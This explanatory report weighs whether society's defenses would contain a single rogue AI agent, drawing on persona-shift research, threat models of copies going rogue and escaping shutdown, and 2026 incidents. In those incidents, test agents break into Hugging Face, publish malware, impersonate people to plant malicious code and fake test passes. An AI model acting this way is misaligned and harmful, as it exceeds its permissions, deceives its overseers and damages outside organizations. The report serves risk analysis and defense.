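# Whether society's defenses limit the damage from a single rogue AI agent

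## What does it mean to say that society would contain a rogue AI agent?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user authorized. Early discussion mostly concerned a machine far more intelligent than people. People began to worry about more ordinary systems once companies let language models, the technology behind chatbots, operate software on their own. In 2026, some of these agents attacked outside organizations. A common reply is that a single rogue agent would do little damage. Banks would block its transfers, engineers would restore what it deleted, courts would pursue whoever ran it, and the many AI systems that still behaved as intended would help stop it. On this view, developers need not make every agent perfectly reliable, because society limits the damage from any one failure.

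A developer trains a model once and then runs many copies of it. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands can run at once. Each instance has its own task and its own context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier exchanges it works from. An agent is an instance that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Agents often work for hours with little supervision.

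The word "rogue" describes what the agent does, not how bad the result is. Some writers use it more strictly. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. An agent that empties one company's bank account is not rogue by that definition, so using it would settle the question of how far the damage goes by definition rather than by evidence.

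Societal defenses are protections outside both the developer and the agent's operator: financial controls, redundant infrastructure, law, security teams and other AI systems. Training a model to behave well and the developer's own monitoring matter a great deal, but they do not count as societal defenses because the containment argument concerns what happens after they have failed.

### One copy or every copy

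All instances of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If training has left a harmful goal in those weights, every copy has that goal, and the copies could all defect together. In that case, a security team that relied on the same model to guard its network would find those copies helping the intruder. If instead something in a single run leads one instance astray, the thousands of other instances can still be used against it.

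In *AI might surprise itself by going rogue*, David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, describes three ways every copy of a model might go rogue at once. The models might already be secretly scheming. A model might reflect for longer in use than it did in testing, conclude that obedience does not serve its values, and pass that conclusion to other copies. Or many copies might meet the same new situation, such as a major news event, and react the same way. Unlike scheming, the last two require no prior plan, only a disposition that testing has not triggered, so good test results are limited evidence that the copies will not go rogue.

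The argument that a single failure is a real possibility rests on the persona shift, a change in the character that a model acts out. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training on text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The other characters may remain in the model after this later training.

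*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports an experiment on moving a model away from that default. The researchers opened conversations with Qwen 3 32B, a publicly available model, by combining 275 role instructions with ten harmless questions. They measured how far each opening had moved the model's internal activity from its Assistant pattern, then asked a harmful question. The model very rarely gave a harmful answer when it was close to the Assistant pattern, but harmful answers became possible farther away. Distance was not the only factor, since the model complied more often as a "demon" than as an "angel", although the two roles were about equally far from the pattern. The researchers assigned these roles deliberately and measured answers to questions, not hours of independent action. The result therefore shows that one conversation's context can change one instance's conduct, but not how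 often an agent would shift unprompted or whether a shift would stay in one run if many instances read the same text.

### The argument in five premises

The containment argument is strongest as a chain of claims about a single agent, each open to a particular objection.

1. One agent has limited resources. It begins with the money, computing power and permissions of one deployment, which are small beside those of the institutions around it. Replication, in which an agent starts further copies of itself on computers it controls, would defeat this premise.
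2. Serious harm takes many steps. To steal a large sum, an agent has to gain access, find the accounts, order the transfers and move the money beyond recall. An advantage for attackers weakens this premise if AI makes each step fast and cheap.
3. Each step meets a check, such as a password, a payment limit or a second person's approval. The objection here is common-cause failure, the failure of several safeguards together because they share a weakness. Guards that are copies of one model are an obvious candidate. An attacker's advantage also bears on this premise, since it may let an agent defeat checks that have nothing in common.
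4. Detection comes before disaster. Failed attempts leave traces, and somebody notices them while the harm is still small. An agent that acts faster than people can respond, or that hides a copy before anyone looks, escapes this premise.
5. Losses can be repaired. Banks reverse transfers, engineers restore data and insurers pay claims. Irreversible actions, whose harm nobody can repair after discovering it, are the exception.

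People are most confident in the first premise. In the discussion under *The bullseye framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that a single AI agent could gain control of the world only if it were better than the vast majority of human and AI agents, and that the gains from specialization make this extremely unlikely. Another replied that even unspecialized AI systems might eventually surpass the most specialized humans. The exchange is about world domination, but an agent can do serious damage with much less power, by getting past a single defense.

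An agent's resources can also change. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) identify three things besides a system's own abilities that affect what it can do: the setting it works in, the opportunities for action in that setting, and the permissions its operators grant. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen all three. An agent with read-only access to a test database and an agent that runs a hospital's network may be instances of the same model, so "one agent" is a poor measure of the size of a threat.

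### A simple model of the damage

The premises fit into a short formula:

Damage = (rate of harm × containment time) − losses restored

Containment time runs from the agent's first harmful action until it can do no more harm. Limited resources, the number of steps required and the checks along the way reduce the rate of harm. Detection shortens containment time if someone can act on it, and repair reduces the damage that remains.

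In an invented case, an agent in a company's accounts department starts to divert supplier payments at $20,000 an hour. The bank freezes the account after 30 hours, when $600,000 has gone, and recovers $450,000, so the damage is $150,000. If the bank had acted after 15 hours and recovered the same share, the damage would have been $75,000. The company would have lost the full $600,000 if the agent had put the money beyond recovery.

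The formula assumes a steady rate of damage, but the rate may vary in real attacks. An agent could spend 29 hours gaining access and do all its damage in the thirtieth. A response at hour 28 would then prevent all the damage, but one at hour 30 would be too late to prevent any. The rate also rises if the agent replicates. Suppose the number of copies doubles every ten hours and each copy diverts payments at the original rate. One copy works for the first ten hours, two for the next ten and four for the last ten, so together they take $1.4 million in the same 30 hours.

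A bound is an upper limit on the damage one agent can do, and a low average does not establish one. Suppose that 1,000 rogue agents appear. In 999 cases the damage is $150,000, and in one case the agent reaches a payment network and its backups and causes $500 million in damage. The average is about $650,000, which an insurer could easily cover, but the worst case is about 770 times larger. If each incident independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 incidents include no disaster. Anyone who judged the defenses on that record might mistake the typical loss of $150,000 for the most an agent could do.

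Some defenses put a true ceiling on the harm an agent can do. If the agent can reach only one account, which holds $2 million and allows no overdraft, it cannot take more than $2 million, however long it runs and however inattentive the bank is. Quick detection can also set a ceiling, but only if the rate of harm has a firm maximum and detection never comes late. Most societal defenses make bad outcomes rarer, which lowers the average harm without lowering the ceiling.

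The field's terms can make this difference hard to see. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost, so it includes national emergencies. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. People who say society would contain a rogue agent usually mean that the event would stay a deviation, which is a much stronger claim than that humanity would survive.

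### The case for resilience

The fullest case for relying on defenses outside the model is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They argue that people and institutions can keep control of AI much as they have of earlier technologies, and that the primary defense against misaligned AI "lies downstream" of the model, where its actions take effect.

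Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work even when the model can't make that distinction, and decades of attacks by humans have shaped them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defenses society needs against misuse will also protect it against misaligned systems. Existing controls on consequential decisions, "from financial controls to safety regulations", add further protection.

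They also borrow measures from safety engineering and computer security that don't require anyone to know why an agent misbehaved. These measures match the terms of the damage model fairly well. "Least privilege", the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires, lowers the rate of harm. Circuit breakers, which halt operations automatically when a measure crosses a threshold, shorten containment time. Designs that make actions reversible increase how much defenders can restore.

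They also argue that organizations screen systems before trusting them. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would immediately be shut down and redesigned, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This argument is persuasive for a system that misbehaves regularly, but less so for a persona shift, because a model that behaves well in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 will probably pass the screening. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, adds that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, even if hospitals and courts are cautious.

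Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. They concede that an agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, but answer that such concentration of power is itself the bigger problem. They also raise the possibility that an agent run by an obscure company "escapes" and copies itself, and leave it to their discussion of misalignment. There they make the general case for downstream defenses but do not return to copying. This omission is serious because the containment argument is about a single agent, and copying would turn one agent into many.

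Kapoor and Narayanan favor a policy of resilience, which they describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm". They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models in few hands, because it depends on a single chokepoint. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and society responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this transition was painful and that the next one will be too. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended, and that attackers can use AI even while these organizations are slow to adopt it.

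Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of faster progress in AI capabilities, which they expect to continue. They regard institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. Their portfolio of defenses includes alignment, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today". The view has also spread outside academia, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes technical alignment as only one part of the solution.

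Advocates who call resilience neglected claim that society could build defenses that contain the damage, or come close, and that this would be a better use of effort than trying to perfect models or confine them. They are not claiming that today's defenses already do so. People who cite the normal-technology view as a reason to relax about rare misbehavior are mistaking a proposal for a description of current defenses.

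Krueger disputes the relaxed version in an essay for his newsletter, The Real AI. He complains that many people and papers treat it as good news if AI systems lie, cheat, steal or kill only about 1% of the time. They seem to assume that a few rogue systems do not matter much, and he has never seen anyone argue for that assumption to his satisfaction. Narayanan and Kapoor do not fully supply that argument, since they present their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

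Krueger's own evidence is a scenario exercise in Washington, based on "AI 2027". The AI in the game went rogue conspicuously and the players shut down AI systems internationally, but the full lockdown took months. By then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would outmaneuver everyone. This outcome reflects what the players found plausible and assumes a superintelligent opponent, so the exercise is useful mainly for showing where the premises could fail. The players detected the problem early but still did not contain it in time. Krueger also notes that they had switched off the AI systems that might have fought the rogue one, though he doubts the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that well-behaved AI systems could match whatever a rogue one does.

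### How the answer changes with capability

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different agents in mind. A superhuman agent would outperform the best human experts and organizations at nearly everything relevant to an attack. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls suit systems near human level, and might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. It argues that they fail against more capable systems because everyday computer security assumes that defenders know which of their own tools they can trust, that attackers spend less than a national intelligence service would, and that no hacker escapes the legal order altogether or rewrites it. A superhuman adversary could violate all of these assumptions. The checks in the third premise might still exist, but their record against human criminals would be weak evidence of how well they would work against such an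 agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that such an agent will exist in the relevant sense, rather than arguing that it could be contained. They expect people working with AI to keep pace with AI working alone. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limits of persuasion should lie at the level of the best humans. If Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is right, the containment argument has to deal only with agents at or below expert level. If it is wrong, some of their own recommendations could backfire. They acknowledge that promoting open models might make a superintelligence harder to control.

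An agent at expert human level would match a skilled hacker, fraudster or corrupt employee. Society developed its defenses to stop such people, so the record of those defenses is good evidence of how well they would contain the agent. The containment argument is therefore most plausible at this level. The record still somewhat overstates the protection, because unlike a human expert, an agent can work around the clock, isn't deterred by prison and may be able to copy itself.

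Present agents are not uniformly below that level. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI systems achieve on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Breaking into a computer is closer to an easily checked task, since the attempt plainly works or fails, while running a long campaign against defenders who adapt is closer to an open-ended one. A present agent may therefore be expert at one step of an attack but clumsy at carrying out the whole. Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that superintelligent rogue AI could destroy humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported. Less capable systems could still cause many smaller disasters, and society's defenses have begun to face real tests in this range.

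## What stopped the AI agents that attacked outside organizations in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies were responsible for most of these tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran another. The agents reached outsiders' systems in all of the tests, but only OpenAI's broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet.

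According to the containment argument, someone outside the developer will notice a rogue agent and stop it before it does much harm. The 2026 incidents are a fair test of ordinary defenses because the organizations attacked had no warning. A small loss supports the argument much less if the tester ended the incident or the agent stopped on its own.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a given software flaw. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Some of the agents running on these models inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, held information that would help them pass.

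The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' records.

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
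| 10 | Agents find working credentials for user accounts | Nobody notices |
| 11–12 | Agents run commands on production systems and gain administrative access | Many of the agents' runs stop at about 01:30 UTC on July 12 |
| 13 | Security staff cut off the remaining agents | Nobody notices |
| 16 | The company discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it | |
| 17 | | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is safe |
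| 19 | | Monitoring raises an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 | The company confirms that it has already replaced two credentials OpenAI found | OpenAI links the two events, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 | | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and they downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from a single worker to administrative access across several server clusters in under 13 hours. An old configuration mistake made this easier by letting one stolen credential open several clusters, which is a small example of common-cause failure.

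METR places the first command at about 16:00 UTC on Saturday, July 11, so the agents had administrative access by early Sunday morning. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later forensic report. Some agents therefore had well over 30 hours in which they could probably have done serious damage. Hugging Face ended the intrusion, but its defenses don't explain why the agents destroyed so little before then.

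Hugging Face credits the detection to AI tools that sorted through alerts from its security systems and connected several that pointed to the same compromise. According to noze's summary of the forensic report, several layers of security had produced signals, but the company had not given them high enough priority, so nobody saw the whole picture while the attack was under way. The two accounts can both be true if the tools connected the alerts only near the end of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. After the detection, its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days, although commercial models refused to help and they had to run one themselves.

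The attack ended only partly because of the defenders. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the roughly 700 agents involved stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR's investigators do not know why. They think an outside process probably killed the runs, because they had not seen the agents discuss many budgets running out at once, but they did not examine how the individual records ended. Activity also fell because the attack was not producing anything useful for passing the test. noze reports 7,677 recorded actions for July 11, 3,892 for July 12 and 1,130 for July 13, so the volume had roughly halved before Hugging Face cut off any of the agents.

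The cut-off still mattered for the remaining agents. One of them found that its access had failed, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. With access, it would presumably have carried on. But the coordinators had stopped at about the time the agents were gaining administrative access, and nobody knows what they would have done with it. If the coordinators had still been running on Monday, Hugging Face would have faced a larger and better organized attack, and its response might not have been enough.

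OpenAI had earlier warnings than Hugging Face but used them less effectively. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrative control of an internal software service. They shut the service down and fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The fourth premise of the containment argument is that detection comes before disaster. In this case detection came two weeks before the intrusion but didn't help, because nobody understood what the alert meant.

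The July 19 alert was about attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing tied it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Containment at Hugging Face had taken about two and a half days from the first successful attack on its production systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 20, about ten days after the credentials were first used on July 10. A victim can shut an agent out of its own systems, but the agent can keep attacking others until whoever controls the computers it runs on turns it off.

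The known losses were modest. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Five of the internal datasets held solutions to cybersecurity tests, according to noze. The company closed the flaws, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. According to its disclosure, it also rebuilt the affected servers. The disclosure does not give their number or their share of all the company's servers, and it does not estimate the cost of staff time, which may have been the largest expense.

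OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created in its own systems, and they started to rebuild a compromised cluster. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so stopping work on it may have cost more than everything else in the incident.

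The explanation of OpenAI's delay comes mostly from OpenAI. METR's investigators agreed not to review how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. Their review also covered events only through July 13, before OpenAI had noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out this date restriction.

### One agent against an open-source project

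The Hugging Face incident is an imperfect test of claims about a single rogue agent because hundreds of agents attacked the company. AISI's incident is a better test, since most of it came from one agent's sustained effort.

AISI set seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all aimed at real people or organizations and all taken between July 25 and July 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

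In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It posed as several people to pressure one of the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment for dangerous software. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them to run its code. AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm from any of this.

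The maintainer and the cautious stranger are societal defenses in the strict sense, because neither was part of the test. Open-source projects review code from strangers because some strangers are careless or dishonest, and that habit also worked against an agent that behaved like a dishonest stranger. This is the clearest evidence for the containment argument in the 2026 record. The check didn't depend on anyone knowing that the code came from an AI system or why the system had gone wrong.

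AISI's own monitoring detected the problem later, on the morning of July 28, when it flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun on July 25, so containment took up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation while it ran. If the maintainer had approved the code on July 25, AISI's response on July 28 would have been too late to keep it out of the project.

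AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Vigilance makes a bad outcome less likely but doesn't limit the damage if one occurs. The maintainer who rejected this change might have missed a subtler one, and an agent can approach many projects with little effort. When someone challenged this agent's request in public, it considered starting again under a new identity.

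### Intrusions that the victims missed

Hugging Face and the maintainer both saw that something was wrong, but other victims did not. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to a total of three organizations.

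The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, identified all three cases the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not detected the activity. Anthropic added that the models had used only basic techniques, so stronger defenses might have stopped them. The containment argument also has to hold for organizations with weak security, because an agent is most likely to get into those.

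Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Krueger complained that some people find it reassuring if AI systems misbehave only 1% of the time. This rate is hundreds of times lower, but Anthropic runs so many tests that it still resulted in three break-ins.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. It was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared a name with a real one, and in four runs it attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic does not describe anyone or anything outside the model interrupting these runs.

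In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, before Anthropic knew what its model had done. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package. One belonged to a security company that ran it as part of its routine checks of new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials through that scanner and used them to get further into its infrastructure.

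In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised an application belonging to one company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own. That it stopped is evidence that alignment training helps, though it went further than Anthropic wanted. The case provides no evidence that the company's defenses would have stopped a model that kept going.

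Theft probably did not continue throughout the months before discovery, because an agent can do nothing once its run ends. But the harm can outlast the run. A company that does not know its credentials were stolen has no reason to replace them, and anyone else who obtains them can use them. The damage model misses this kind of loss because it ends containment time when the agent can do no more harm. Repair also has to wait for discovery, which in this case depended on another developer's incident having become public.

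### How the test conditions affected the outcome

All these agents ran with fewer safeguards than customers' agents have, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records OpenAI checked. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did. These are the developers' own findings, and OpenAI describes some of its experiments as preliminary.

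If the findings hold up, incidents like these should be much rarer in ordinary use. But the findings have little bearing on containment, which begins after the developer's safeguards have failed. The attack on Hugging Face involved real servers and real credentials, and it took place over a weekend. The incidents are therefore reasonable evidence of how well outsiders cope with a rogue agent, even though the test conditions make them a poor guide to how often agents go rogue.

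The defenders could stop the agents more easily because the agents ran on computers that OpenAI, AISI or Anthropic's testing partner could shut down. OpenAI did so within about a day of understanding what was going on, and AISI within about an hour. If the agents had moved to computers of their own, finding them would not have been enough to stop them.

The agents' aims probably mattered more. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Many of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On either account, the agents wanted information and had no use for wrecked servers or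 a ransom. Some tried to falsify records of their work, but METR found that they did this to fool the automated scorer, not people. An agent that set out to do damage could have used the same access far more destructively, and one that tried to hide from security staff could have been harder to find.

Agents without malice can still cause damage. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* noted of the AISI case that agents need no agenda of their own to do so, only a broad goal and access to the real world. Some of AISI's instructions misled the agent into thinking it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the challenge, but agents also exceeded them in runs where they had everything they needed.

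The small losses of 2026 are weak evidence of what a different agent would do. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and for much of each run they treated real companies as part of the exercise. AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A model that believes nothing is real has less reason to hold back, so these agents may have been more reckless than they would be in ordinary work. But they were also less destructive than a hostile agent would be, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

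### Smaller incidents, and the ones nobody recorded

Smaller incidents have also occurred outside these tests. Mawson (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that by October 2026 the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions and unauthorized financial transactions. OpenAI had also disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. In another incident, an OpenAI agent published a secret access key on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while trying to obtain another team's work.

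Some of these incidents happened too fast for anyone to respond. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that misinterpreted a routine task and deleted all of a rental-management platform's data, including the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. The deletion was a mistake, not an attack, but an attack would have been just as fast. Only limits set in advance, or a copy of the data that the agent couldn't reach, could have made a difference.

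In other cases the agents used channels that are open to everybody. Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Police have to accept tips from strangers, so they cannot block a false one the way a network blocks an intruder. They can only investigate, which takes officers' time even if they soon learn the tip is false.

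Counts of incidents vary widely depending on what their compilers include. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 by searching more than 180,000 transcripts shared on the social network X. AInauten's *Immer mehr Vorfälle, in denen AI der Kontrolle entgleitet* reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which also monitors posts on X, counted more than 300 cases in July 2026 alone, almost double the June figure. Some of that growth may reflect wider use of agents, or more interest in posting about them after the Hugging Face attack. Counts also leave out how long each incident lasted and how much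 damage it did, and the containment argument depends on both.

Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect such facts routinely. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), their formal reporting systems gather extensive data on accidents and near misses, which investigators use to find root causes. For AI agents, the public record still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose and what users post. In a survey by the security company Salt Security, which Cross also reported, nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected that an agent had taken unauthorized action in the past year. Suspicions are weak evidence, but if even a small fraction of these incidents were real, most incidents never reach a database.

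Serious incidents can also stay hidden from the public. Agents apparently linked to OpenAI made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki, an incident that the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* dates to May 24, 2026. OpenAI did not disclose it. The public learned of it from a Reuters investigation in early September (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*), more than three months later and well after the company had published its account of the Hugging Face attack.

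The missing incidents are probably skewed toward those that are hard to notice. If an agent had wiped out a bank's records or shut down a hospital network, somebody would have noticed, although they might have blamed a human attacker or an ordinary fault. The record is therefore decent evidence that no single agent had caused a large and visible disaster by late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the theft of data and credentials, which victims may not notice. METR is still adding cases to its list, and Anthropic, which searched its own test records, has urged other developers to do the same.

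## How far do financial controls limit what an agent can take or destroy?

The agents that attacked outside organizations in 2026 mostly targeted information, so they barely tested the defenses that banks and markets have built against theft and error. Four large failures show how those defenses perform under pressure. Human thieves caused two of the failures, and ordinary trading software set off the other two. These cases are still useful evidence because most financial controls act on a payment or an order regardless of who or what sent it.

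### Controls on payments

An agent that works in a company's accounts department and sets out to steal first needs somewhere to send the money. Banks have to verify the identity of a person or company before opening an account, and software can't pass that check as itself. The agent has to take over an existing account, use false documents or find a person to hold an account for it. Identity checks lower the rate of loss by making each new account slow and risky to obtain. They also help with recovery by giving investigators a name to start from.

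The next obstacle is a transaction limit. The bank refuses any transfer above a set amount, or any that would take the day's total over a cap. In the earlier invented case, an agent diverted $20,000 an hour for 30 hours. A cap of $100,000 in any 24 hours would have held the loss to $200,000 instead of $600,000, even if nobody had noticed. But the cap limits the rate of loss only for each account, so an agent with access to ten such accounts could take ten times as much.

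Fraud screening compares each payment with the account's usual pattern and flags those that don't fit. It lowers the rate of loss by blocking some payments, and it shortens containment time if an alert leads someone to freeze the account. A hold delays a payment so that a person can review it before the money leaves, which helps in the same way as faster detection. But screening works only if the theft looks unusual, and an agent that had read a year of the company's invoices could imitate them closely.

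Reversing a payment can recover money that has already left the victim's account. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and the card network can make the merchant's bank return the payment. Bank transfers are harder to undo because the receiving bank can usually return only what is still in the recipient's account, so thieves move the money on quickly.

### Why most of the Bangladesh Bank transfers failed

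In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank faced several of these controls at once. The central bank had an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The thieves sent the New York Fed 35 requests through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions (CU Times, 2016). The New York Fed blocked 30 transfers worth $850 million because of questions about the recipients, but $101 million went through (Fortune, 2016). By value, it stopped 89% of the attempted theft.

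Reuters (2016) found that the New York Fed initially rejected all of the thieves' 35 transfer requests because they lacked the proper SWIFT formatting. Hours later, it approved four of them, worth $81 million, after the thieves corrected the formatting and resubmitted them. The formatting check protected all of the money at first, but an agent could correct such errors in seconds.

Luck also played a part. Unusually large sums and a misspelling helped alert the New York Fed, according to ABA Journal's *Apparent cyberthieves used Bangladesh bank codes to get $100M*. More patient thieves would have requested smaller sums at a time, and a language model would probably not have made the spelling mistake.

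The thieves also tried to delay the response by exploiting the different working weeks in Bangladesh and New York and using malware to cover their tracks. American Express' *The Story of the Bangladeshi Money Transfer Heist* puts the amount recovered at $20 million, about a fifth of what had left the account. The other $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines and from there to casinos, and Fortune (2016) reported in April that most of it was still missing.

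The $81 million lost was the amount that got past the reviewers and out of reach, and nothing in the system capped it there. More carefully prepared requests could have raised the loss to as much as $951 million. The case is good evidence that screening lowers the average loss, but it does little to show that screening sets a maximum.

### Limits that work without a person

Stock trading's version of the transaction limit is the pre-trade risk limit. A broker's software checks each order before it reaches the market and refuses any that would put too much of the firm's money at risk, have an absurd price or size, or appear to be duplicates. If the software enforces these limits automatically, they lower the rate of loss and can cap it. US regulators have required them since 2011 for brokers with direct access to the exchanges.

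Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had limits that didn't stop a faulty program from sending unwanted orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes the failure. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Before August 1, 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. When trading opened on August 1, customers' orders set off an abandoned program on the eighth server. The program's counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled.

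In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

That is about $10.2 million a minute. At a steady rate, an automatic cutoff after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The saving might have been larger, because the rate probably rose partway through. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old program on those as well.

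A working position limit would have reduced Knight's loss far more than a fast cutoff. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. At the average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At that rate, the loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources. But even a $100 million limit would have reduced the loss to about $7 million at the same rate.

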